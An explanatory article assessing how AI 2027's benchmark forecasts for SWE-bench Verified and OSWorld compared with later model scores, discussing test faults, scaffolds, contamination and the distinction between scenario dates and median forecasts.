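# Benchmark scores and task horizons as tests of AI 2027 and similar forecasts

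## What did AI 2027 predict, and what are its yardsticks?

AI 2027 is a scenario, written as a dated story, in which AI systems take over the coding and then the research at a leading AI company, all within 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025 under five names: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who held first place on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at every kind of thinking, would arrive by the end of the decade.

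AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it builds a series of AI models. In mid-2025 companies begin to sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer. These agents fail too often to be widely adopted, though specialised coding agents do better, out of the public eye. Late that year OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. This is an uplift of 1.5, where uplift means the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work. Agent-2 raises the uplift to three in January 2027. Agent-3 follows in March and reaches the milestone that AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. AI passes the human level around the middle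 of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Nobody can check the events of 2027 yet, and outsiders will struggle to check some of them at all. For example, measuring whether AI made a company's algorithms improve 50% faster would ideally require a second copy of the company without AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* complains on its opening page that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and tries to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". To make at least part of its story easier to test, it includes test scores in its footnotes that outsiders could check a year later.

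### What a score and a horizon measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The AI receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix. A program then runs the project's tests, and the fix counts if they pass. A score of 85% means that 425 of the 500 fixes passed. The score doesn't measure how readable the code was or how well the same AI would handle a problem that nobody had described clearly.

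OSWorld (everyday tasks on a real computer desktop) and Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) also give a percentage, but RE-Bench does not. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench from open-ended research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. These tasks have no point at which they are complete, so attempts are scored on how good the result is, and a score can go above 1. *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), reported a median human score of 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight, with the 90th percentile of human attempts at about 1.22. The best AI at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, needed several attempts at each task to score roughly 0.6.

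A task horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled human. For example, if a certain kind of bug takes a skilled programmer one hour to find and fix, an AI that succeeds on half of the tasks of that length has a 50% horizon of one hour, even if it needs only four minutes itself. The same AI's 80% horizon is shorter, because it reaches that reliability only on shorter tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of their two methods for predicting when the superhuman coder would arrive extrapolated the growth of such horizons.

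### The scores in the footnotes

The scenario contains five benchmark thresholds, each a score that AI is to reach on a named test by a stated time. The wording below comes from the copy that Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, posted there with Kokotajlo's permission.

| Date in the story | Forecast, in the footnote's words | Comparison in the footnote | What the AI does in the story |
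|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | "they score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks" | 38% for Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent; 70% for a typical skilled non-expert | Orders a meal or adds up a month's expenses on request; beats Operator but finds few regular users |
| Mid-2025 | "mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified" | No human score; coding agents come to work more like Devin, a commercial product | Takes instructions over Slack or Teams and changes code on its own, sometimes saving days |
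| Early 2026 (Agent-1) | "a score of 80% on OSWorld" | A skilled non-expert | Works like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management" |
| Early 2026 (Agent-1) | "85% on Cybench" | A top professional team, on tasks that take it four hours | Same passage; an earlier chapter also calls Agent-1 a good hacker |
| Early 2026 (Agent-1) | "1.3 on RE-Bench" | Top experts given eight hours on well-defined research-engineering tasks | Same passage; the same chapter has algorithms improving 50% faster |

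AI 2027's two OSWorld entries are slightly inconsistent. The mid-2025 entry puts a typical skilled non-expert at 70%, while the Agent-1 entry equates a skilled non-expert with 80%. The scenario therefore leaves a ten-point range for the score at which AI matches ordinary people at using a computer.

Agent-1's date is also imprecise. OpenBrain finishes training the model in late 2025, uses it internally and then releases it, but its three scores appear in a footnote to the chapter on early 2026. A grader could fairly compare them with either companies' internal models at the turn of the year or the models available to the public that spring. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the gap between a company's internal and public models at 1.2 months, with a range from about a week to six months, so the choice can shift a verdict by as much as half a year.

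The abilities in the right-hand column are rather modest for such high scores. AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as matching top professional teams at hacking tasks but bad at simple tasks that go on for long, such as playing an unfamiliar video game. Lifland and Jurkovic were similarly cautious about RE-Bench. They would treat the test as saturated (too easy to separate the best models) at a score of 1.5, but they thought even an AI that reached it would still need substantial supervision on a real eight-hour task. So neither AI 2027 nor Lifland and Jurkovic offered these scores as proof that an AI could do a person's job. AI 2027 itself depicts agents in 2026 that score well but work clumsily, so critics who find such agents have not contradicted it.

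AI 2027 predicted that all five thresholds would be reached by early 2026. It gave no test scores for the year or so between then and the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder, so the main yardstick for that period is the task horizon, which it expected to double faster and faster.

### A scenario is not a median forecast

AI 2027's authors did not place a great deal of confidence in the year 2027, which matters if that year passes without the predicted event.

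Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published separate forecasts for the superhuman coder alongside the story, using a stricter definition. Under it, an AI company can use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and he gave an 80% chance that the date lay between 2026 and 2040. Lifland's median was 2030, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave a joint median of 2033, with a range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

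The published medians thus ranged from 2028 to 2033, but only Lifland among these forecasters helped write the scenario. The scenario's own authors had medians from 2028 to 2030, as they noted in it, and their most likely year (the mode) was 2027 or 2028. The mode can be earlier than the median because the uncertainty is lopsided. A superhuman coder could hardly arrive before 2025, but it could arrive in 2040 or 2060. Each of those late years has a small probability, but together they make the median later than the mode.

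Alexander told readers to think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, meaning that progress would be slower in about four in five possible futures. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever". The scenario also calls the jump from research engineer to better-than-everyone within 2027 "roughly our median guess", but this refers to the speed of the jump, which the authors thought could be five times slower or faster.

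Some arithmetic shows what a missed date does to a forecast of this kind. Suppose that someone gives a 20% chance to a world at least as fast as the scenario's. Suppose also, with figures invented for the example, that a fast world would reach some early score on time with probability 0.8 and a slower world with probability 0.3. If the score comes late, the chance of living in a fast world becomes

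(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.60, or about 7%.

If AI reaches the score on time, the same calculation gives 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%. A miss therefore substantially weakens the case for the 2027 scenario. It weakens the case for a 2030 median much less, because a forecaster with that median had already put most of their probability on slower progress.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere that compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. Some of the articles also implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, which they say they never were. Their medians did move later, however. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as top experts) moved from 2028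 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group has updated its forecasts again since then.

The distinction does not excuse every wrong forecast, though. AI 2027 describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because for those years it mostly extended straight lines, including trends in benchmark performance. Its footnotes state the scores as forecasts without ranges. The scores were also fairly close to what other forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict scores on several of the same tests. At the time, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%, or 71.7% once OpenAI's o3 model came out, and the median participant expected 88% for 2025. On RE-Bench, the median participant expected a rise from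 0.6 to 1.1. AI 2027 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, perhaps half a year ahead of the survey. If such a score came late, the authors had misjudged a near-term trend, regardless of their longer medians for the events of 2027.

How late AI reaches a threshold is more informative than whether it missed the predicted date. Delays of three months and two years are both misses, but only the second makes the 2027 timeline look hopeless. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, takes the same view and focuses mainly on how fast progress had moved relative to the scenario.

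### Which other forecasts can be checked this way

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is the closest match to AI 2027's footnotes, because it asked forecasters to predict scores on named tests by a given date. It included no scenario, so it tests how well forecasters predict benchmark scores but not how well they predict what AI would be doing in offices and laboratories.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which goes year by year up to 2026. It could not have included predicted scores on any of the four tests in AI 2027, because all four date from 2023 or later. A grader has to check its predictions of events instead, such as whether AI could play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level by 2025.

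*Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that models will outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, but it doesn't specify a test for this. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the prediction as on track, citing about 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a test of knowledge work, and about 80% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. Those are sensible choices, but the grader made them two years after the prediction, and a sceptic could have chosen other tests. Where the essay is ambiguous, the scorecard grades what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken it to mean, and acknowledges that this choice matters to its one verdict of "Wrong".

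Kokotajlo and colleagues named their tests in advance, so nobody can now swap in a more flattering or harsher test without readers noticing. But this also makes their forecasts depend on four particular tests, including whatever faults other people later found in them.

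## Did coding agents reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified?

Coding agents reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified about seven months later than AI 2027 expected. The best models of August 2025 scored about 75%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass 85% on its developer's own figures, scoring 93.9% in April 2026. By then OpenAI had reported that many of the problems agents still failed were faulty, so flaws in the test may explain part of the delay.

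### How the test works

The 500 issues (bug reports or requests) come from twelve Python projects whose developers have since resolved them. The agent edits the code as it was before the developers' fix, and its set of edits is called a patch. The patch is then judged by tests the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of these tests. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

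One benchmark problem concerns SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that its function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and included the line of code that caused the crash. The grading test runs the same line and checks that the function returns 2*x/(x-1). Any patch that repairs the function will pass, so the problem is fair.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained many unfair problems. In one, a user complained that a function in the library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The developers eventually decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI created the Verified set to remove such problems. It hired 93 software developers, had three of them review each of 1,699 problems, and threw out any problem that at least one of the three considered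 seriously flawed. This removed 68% of the problems.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified are fairly easy. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) reported that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Only three problems would take more than four hours. Nearly half of all the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. A very high score would therefore be good evidence that an agent can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design new software.

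### From 65% to 93.9%

AI 2027 didn't state a starting score, and graders have since used different ones. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, started from about 65%, the top score on the public leaderboard in April 2025. The AI Futures Project started from 72% when it graded its own forecast. The forecast therefore required a gain of either 20 or 13 points in about five months. The deadline was also ambiguous until Lifland explained in the comments on wingspan's post that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

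Even the larger gain was not an outlandish prediction. As Aaron Staley pointed out in the same comments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models had scored 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. The scores rose by about 3.5 points a month, and a straight line through them reaches 83% at the end of August.

Progress then slowed. In August, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 problems, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the test. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower GPT-5's score to about 71.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on 24 November, and no model beat it for a few months. The table of developers' scores in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, both in February 2026.

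Coding agents passed 85% on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%, thirteen points above Opus 4.6. Anthropic had been using an early version of the model internally since 24 February, but the score is for the final version. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. On 16 April it released Claude Opus 4.7, for which it reported 87.6%.

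All of these figures come from the companies that built the models, and R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified those for Mythos Preview. Outside testers got lower scores for Opus 4.7, with Epoch AI measuring 83% and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reporting 82.0%, both below the threshold. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 88.6% in Vals AI's runs, and by 1 September 2026 sixteen models had passed 85% there, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 93.0% at about four cents per problem. Vals AI then stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated. Going by independent tests, the crossing would therefore be somewhat later than April, but still well within 2026.

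### Which attempts should count

The scores given so far are for one attempt at each problem. Mythos Preview's 93.9% is an average over five trials, which makes the figure more stable but doesn't give the model extra chances. Developers have also published higher scores that involve extra chances or extra software, and on some of these AI 2027's forecast looks much more accurate.

Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and sometimes repeated attempts. Brand and Denain noted that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. But an elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. Vals AI got 88.6% from Opus 4.8 with a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, though Claude Code cost about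 a third as much per problem.

Repeated attempts can raise a score in two ways. The more generous method counts a problem as solved if any one of several patches passes the hidden tests. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a certain bug on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. But a programmer with a new bug has no hidden tests to identify the good patch. The stricter method submits only the patch that a second model scores highest. Anthropic used this method for its "parallel" results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2%.

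Some companies build a whole system around existing models. Blitzy (2025), which sells coding software, announced a score of 86.8% on 9 September 2025. If that score counts, coding agents reached 85% nine days later than AI 2027 predicted.

| What counts | Around April 2025 | Around the end of August 2025 | When 85% came |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 74.9% (GPT-5) | April 2026, seven months late |
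| Several attempts, one patch chosen | 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 80% (Claude Sonnet 4) | Still short in late September 2025, at 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Any system | About 65% (top of the leaderboard) | 86.8% (Blitzy's own claim) | 9 September 2025, nine days late |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), another forum post, treated Claude Sonnet 4.5's parallel score of 82% as the relevant one and concluded that the scenario was behind schedule by "weeks, not months". It argued that benchmarks measure what AI can do rather than what it costs, and that earlier models could not have achieved such a score at any price. A critic replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts went into the score, and that the model choosing between patches might do worse on projects outside the test.

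The critic's best point was that anyone who counts parallel attempts in September must also count them in April, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had 70.3%. Counting them brings the September score closer to 85%, but progress was still slower than forecast. On that basis, the forecast amounts to a gain of 15 points in five months, or three a month, while the actual gain was 12 points in six months, or two a month.

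A single attempt seems like the fairest standard for AI 2027's prediction. Its footnote predicts the score of "agents", which could cover any of the three rows, but the passage it belongs to is about coding agents that ordinary employees give instructions to. Brand and Denain favour single attempts because they are closest to what the user of a coding tool gets. The AI Futures Project also used Opus 4.1's 74.5% when it graded the prediction, although a more flattering figure was available. SWE-bench's maintainers similarly separate their full leaderboard, which accepts any kind of system, from a "Bash Only" list, which compares models in one simple setup. Blitzy's result, if accurate, still suggests that the models of September 2025 could reach 85% with enough software built around them.

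### OpenAI's audit of the test

In February 2026, with the best score stuck at about 81%, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

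The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details a correct patch need not have. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The hidden test imports a function named get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that weren't requested. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a human-written patch that fixed three.

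The faulty problems number 82 (59.4% of 138), which leaves 418 of the 500 without a known fault. An agent that solved all 418 and none of the others would score 83.6%, slightly below AI 2027's threshold of 85%.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain gave a lower estimate of the share of bad problems, between 5% and 10%, after checking 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and rejecting 14. The 82 problems OpenAI rejected make up 16.4% of the test. OpenAI used more reviewers on a larger sample, and it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a problem set it had assembled. Epoch AI, which published the lower estimate, now labels the test "Flawed".

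Models can exceed this ceiling, though. Mythos Preview's 93.9% corresponds to about 469 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones, even if it solved every sound problem. Opus 5 must have passed at least 67. A good programmer can sometimes guess what an unreasonable test requires by following the conventions of the surrounding code. Another possible explanation is contamination, which means that a model has seen the problems or their solutions in its training data.

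OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it examined. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to fifteen turns to try to draw out details they could only have remembered. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their human fixes. When asked about one Django problem by its identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected rule for valid usernames, along with the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It did not estimate how many points the exposure had added.

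Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6. It had a Claude model compare each patch with the human-written patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems and recalculated the scores. At a fairly strict setting, which removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench variants, Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

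This is better evidence that Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6 than that it could reach 85% without remembering solutions. It could have remembered some and still be a much better programmer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself observed that its results were consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder problems. Its method also relies on similarities in the text of the patches, so it could easily miss a model that had only remembered the name of a required parameter. Such knowledge matters at 85%, because no agent could reach that score without passing at least seven of the 82 faulty problems.

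### The successor test

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark run by the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public problems require larger changes across several files. OpenAI had found fewer traces of contamination there when it questioned models, and no model could recite a complete human-written patch.

Scores on Pro soon rose sharply too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* lists some of the scores in between: 53.4% for Opus 4.6, 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may be due to better scaffolds. Quesma independently confirmed a score of 66.5% for Blitzy at a time when the best model by itself scored 57.7%.

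The score of 23.3% dates from November 2025 at the latest, and Opus 4.6 had more than doubled it by February 2026. Yet on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.5. Coding agents were evidently still improving during those months, even though scores on the older test did not rise.

But Pro had the same weakness. OpenAI flagged 286 suspicious problems with an automated filter and had them reviewed twice. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the test. Human engineers, five per problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

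A score of 80.3% on a test that is 30% broken again means that models passed problems they had no fair way to pass, worth at least ten percentage points. Some of the broken problems, however, are too lenient, with tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems in the test, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Faults in Pro can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so the rise in Pro scores is better evidence that agents improved than of how good they had become.

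### Slow agents or a faulty test?

The faults in SWE-bench Verified don't excuse the miss in August 2025. Reviewers had found nothing wrong with 83.6% of the problems, and Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, so it failed at least 45 of those problems. Later results confirm that agents were failing many problems that could be solved. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 solved 345 problems and Opus 5 solved 485. Even if the 140 additional problems included all 82 faulty ones, the other 58 were sound. The difference was especially large on problems that take an engineer one to four hours, of which GPT-5 solved 26% and Opus 5 solved 90%. Contamination may have helped Opus 5 with some of these, but probably not with most of them.

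The forecast overestimated the rate of improvement. The AI Futures Project started from 72% and expected a gain of 13 points, about 11.6 of which an agent could have gained on sound problems alone, but the best agents gained fewer than three. From wingspan's lower starting point of 65%, they gained about ten of the 20 points required. A repaired test would have given higher scores, but it would also have raised the starting point. If all of Opus 4.1's successes were on sound problems, it solved 89% of those, which is above the threshold. The same correction would raise the AI Futures Project's 72% to as much as 86%, and nobody would then have predicted 85% for the summer.

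The faults probably explain much more of what happened afterwards. By November 2025 the best score was within three points of 83.6%, and it stayed there while scores on SWE-bench Pro kept climbing. Agents improved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted up to the summer of 2025, but from the end of that year the test was a poor measure of their progress. The full seven-month delay therefore likely overstates how far coding agents had fallen behind the scenario.

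## Did computer-use agents reach 65% on OSWorld?

AI 2027's forecast for desktop work was much closer than its forecast for coding. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the end of August 2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. At the end of July, the best system scored 60.76%. Another system passed 65% in October, and in late November a model did so without elaborate software around it. Agents therefore reached 65% between a few weeks and three months late. It is less clear how much desktop skill these scores reflect, because an agent can do nearly half of the tasks largely by writing code, and the benchmark's developers fixed many tasks between the forecast and the results.

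### How the test works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* from forums, tutorials and their own brainstorming. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and use common applications such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. One application is enough for 268 of the tasks, and the other 101 use several. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the software lacks the requested feature, and an agent passes these by recognising that they can't be done.

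Each task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset, with the necessary files in place and often a program already open. The agent receives an instruction and a view of the screen. It responds with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a keystroke, sees the result, and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit. A script written for that task then checks the final state of the machine, regardless of how the agent reached it.

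In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The spreadsheet is already open when the agent starts. A person would select cells and copy values down with the mouse and keyboard. For spreadsheet tasks like this one, a script retrieves the finished file and checks its contents.

OSWorld's human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or applications before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The best model of early 2024 completed 12.24%. AI 2027's figure of 70% for a typical skilled non-expert is close to the students' result.

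### When agents passed 65%

The scores below come from both models working largely on their own and systems that put a scaffold around one or more models. Every score after Operator's dates from after the July 2025 release of OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark.

| Date | System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | Operator | 38% | One model, original OSWorld |
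| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | One model |
| 28 July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | Scaffold |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | One model |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | About 70% | Scaffold |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | One model |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 combined with Opus 4.5 | 72.6% | Scaffold |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | One model |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | One model |

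The two July scores are the most reliable because XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, ran the agents itself and reported the results in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Agent S3 are their developers' claims. The scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 appear in Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, and the December score comes from the news site Aigazine.

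Scaffolds greatly raised OSWorld scores in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% by itself, depending on how many steps XLANG Lab allowed it, but 56.0% inside a scaffold called Agent S2.5. Whether AI 2027's forecast was right therefore depends on whether scores achieved with scaffolds count.

If systems like CoACT-1 and Agent S3 count, the forecast was only weeks late. CoACT-1 scored 60.76% a month before the deadline, about 15 tasks short of the threshold, and Agent S3 had comfortably passed it by October. As with SWE-bench Verified, the word "agents" in the forecast could include such systems.

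If only single models count, the best score in August was Claude Sonnet 4's, which was 21 points short of the threshold. It was only about six points above Operator's, and the forecast required a gain of 27. Sonnet 4.5 then gained about 18 points over Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 passed the threshold twelve weeks after the deadline. This second standard seems somewhat fairer, since AI 2027 compared its 65% with Operator, a commercial product built on one model. Even by this standard, the delay was less than half as long as the seven months on SWE-bench Verified.

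AI 2027 also expected a score of 80% by early 2026. GPT-5.4 was five points short in March. By June, R&D World listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Fable 5 at 85.0%, so public models again reached the predicted score a few months late at most.

### Repairs to the test

AI 2027 made its prediction in April 2025, when OSWorld still contained many faults that its developers later fixed. About ten people at XLANG Lab spent two months dealing with more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks had broken because they relied on live websites. One involved exporting a file from speedtest.net, which had since removed the export feature. Other sites had begun to block automated visitors.

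Some of the scripts also rejected correct work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent might reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the repaired script is supposed to accept both. The developers had marked another task as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab said it had mainly changed the scripts, and had edited instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. But Epoch AI found in a review of OSWorld that the July release had changed most of the instructions as well as the scripts, and that the developers had since edited about another 10% of instructions. Its reviewers considered the value of comparisons over time uncertain. XLANG Lab itself asked people to compare new results with its re-run scores rather than the old ones.

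Operator's 38% and Opus 4.5's 66.3% are therefore not strictly comparable. The repairs probably raised scores overall, since most of the published examples involve tasks that had become impossible or scripts that were too strict. This favours the forecast, because an agent that scored 65% on the repaired test in October might have scored a little less on the test that AI 2027 named.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. In July 2025 XLANG Lab was still using the students' score from 2024, though students might also do better on the repaired tasks. The December system's 72.6% beat the old baseline by less than one task, which is hardly evidence that agents had overtaken people, and GPT-5.4's 75.0% is not much better. Fable 5's 85.0% is stronger evidence, although the students were using unfamiliar software.

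Developers also don't all run the test the same way. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, points out that the number of steps allowed, the system image and the tools available to the agent can differ between self-reported scores.

### What the tasks demand

Epoch AI reviewed 361 of the tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account. One of its two reviewers classified every task and the other checked a random sample. The median task, such as colouring the background of an image green, requires about six actions, and only 12% of tasks require more than twenty.

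About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs. The spreadsheet task described earlier is one of these. Once the agent knows which file is open, it can fill the blanks with a few lines of Python, and the grading script will accept the result. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 downloading Python packages for spreadsheets when its scaffold had no tool for running code.

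Such shortcuts don't matter to someone who just needs a completed spreadsheet. But many programs don't offer them, and an agent could reach AI 2027's threshold without being very good at operating those programs. About 162 of the 361 tasks have a shortcut. An agent that solved all of these would need only 73 of the other 199 (37%) to reach 65% overall, and 145 (73%) to reach 85%. So an agent would need considerable skill with windows and menus to match the scores of mid-2026, but not necessarily those of late 2025.

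About 10% of the tasks still have serious errors. In one, the agent has to find rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grading script requires a noon pick-up time that the instruction doesn't mention. In another, a user wants to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts any reduction, even one that makes the spreadsheet unreadable. Many other instructions are merely ambiguous. For example, the reviewers disagreed about whether a request to "align" a textbox meant moving the box or the text inside it.

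At the forecast's deadline, roughly 36 faulty tasks could have accounted for CoACT-1's shortfall of 15 tasks, but not for Sonnet 4's shortfall of 76. The faults also put a rough ceiling of 90% on honest scores, which agents have now reached. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the benchmark team's own results, which put Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2% in August 2026 and Fable 5 by itself at 86.0%.

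### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

By June 2026 the original OSWorld tasks were too easy to separate the best models. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 new tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the originals. It runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email and banking services, so its tasks don't break when a real site changes.

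One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to charges on a bank statement and recover the employee's details from an old report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

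A script checks the result of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Results can be reported as full completion, the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, or as a partial score, the average share of the available credit it earns. An agent that handles the whole expense claim correctly but overlooks the new email would earn most of the available credit, but the task would not count as fully completed.

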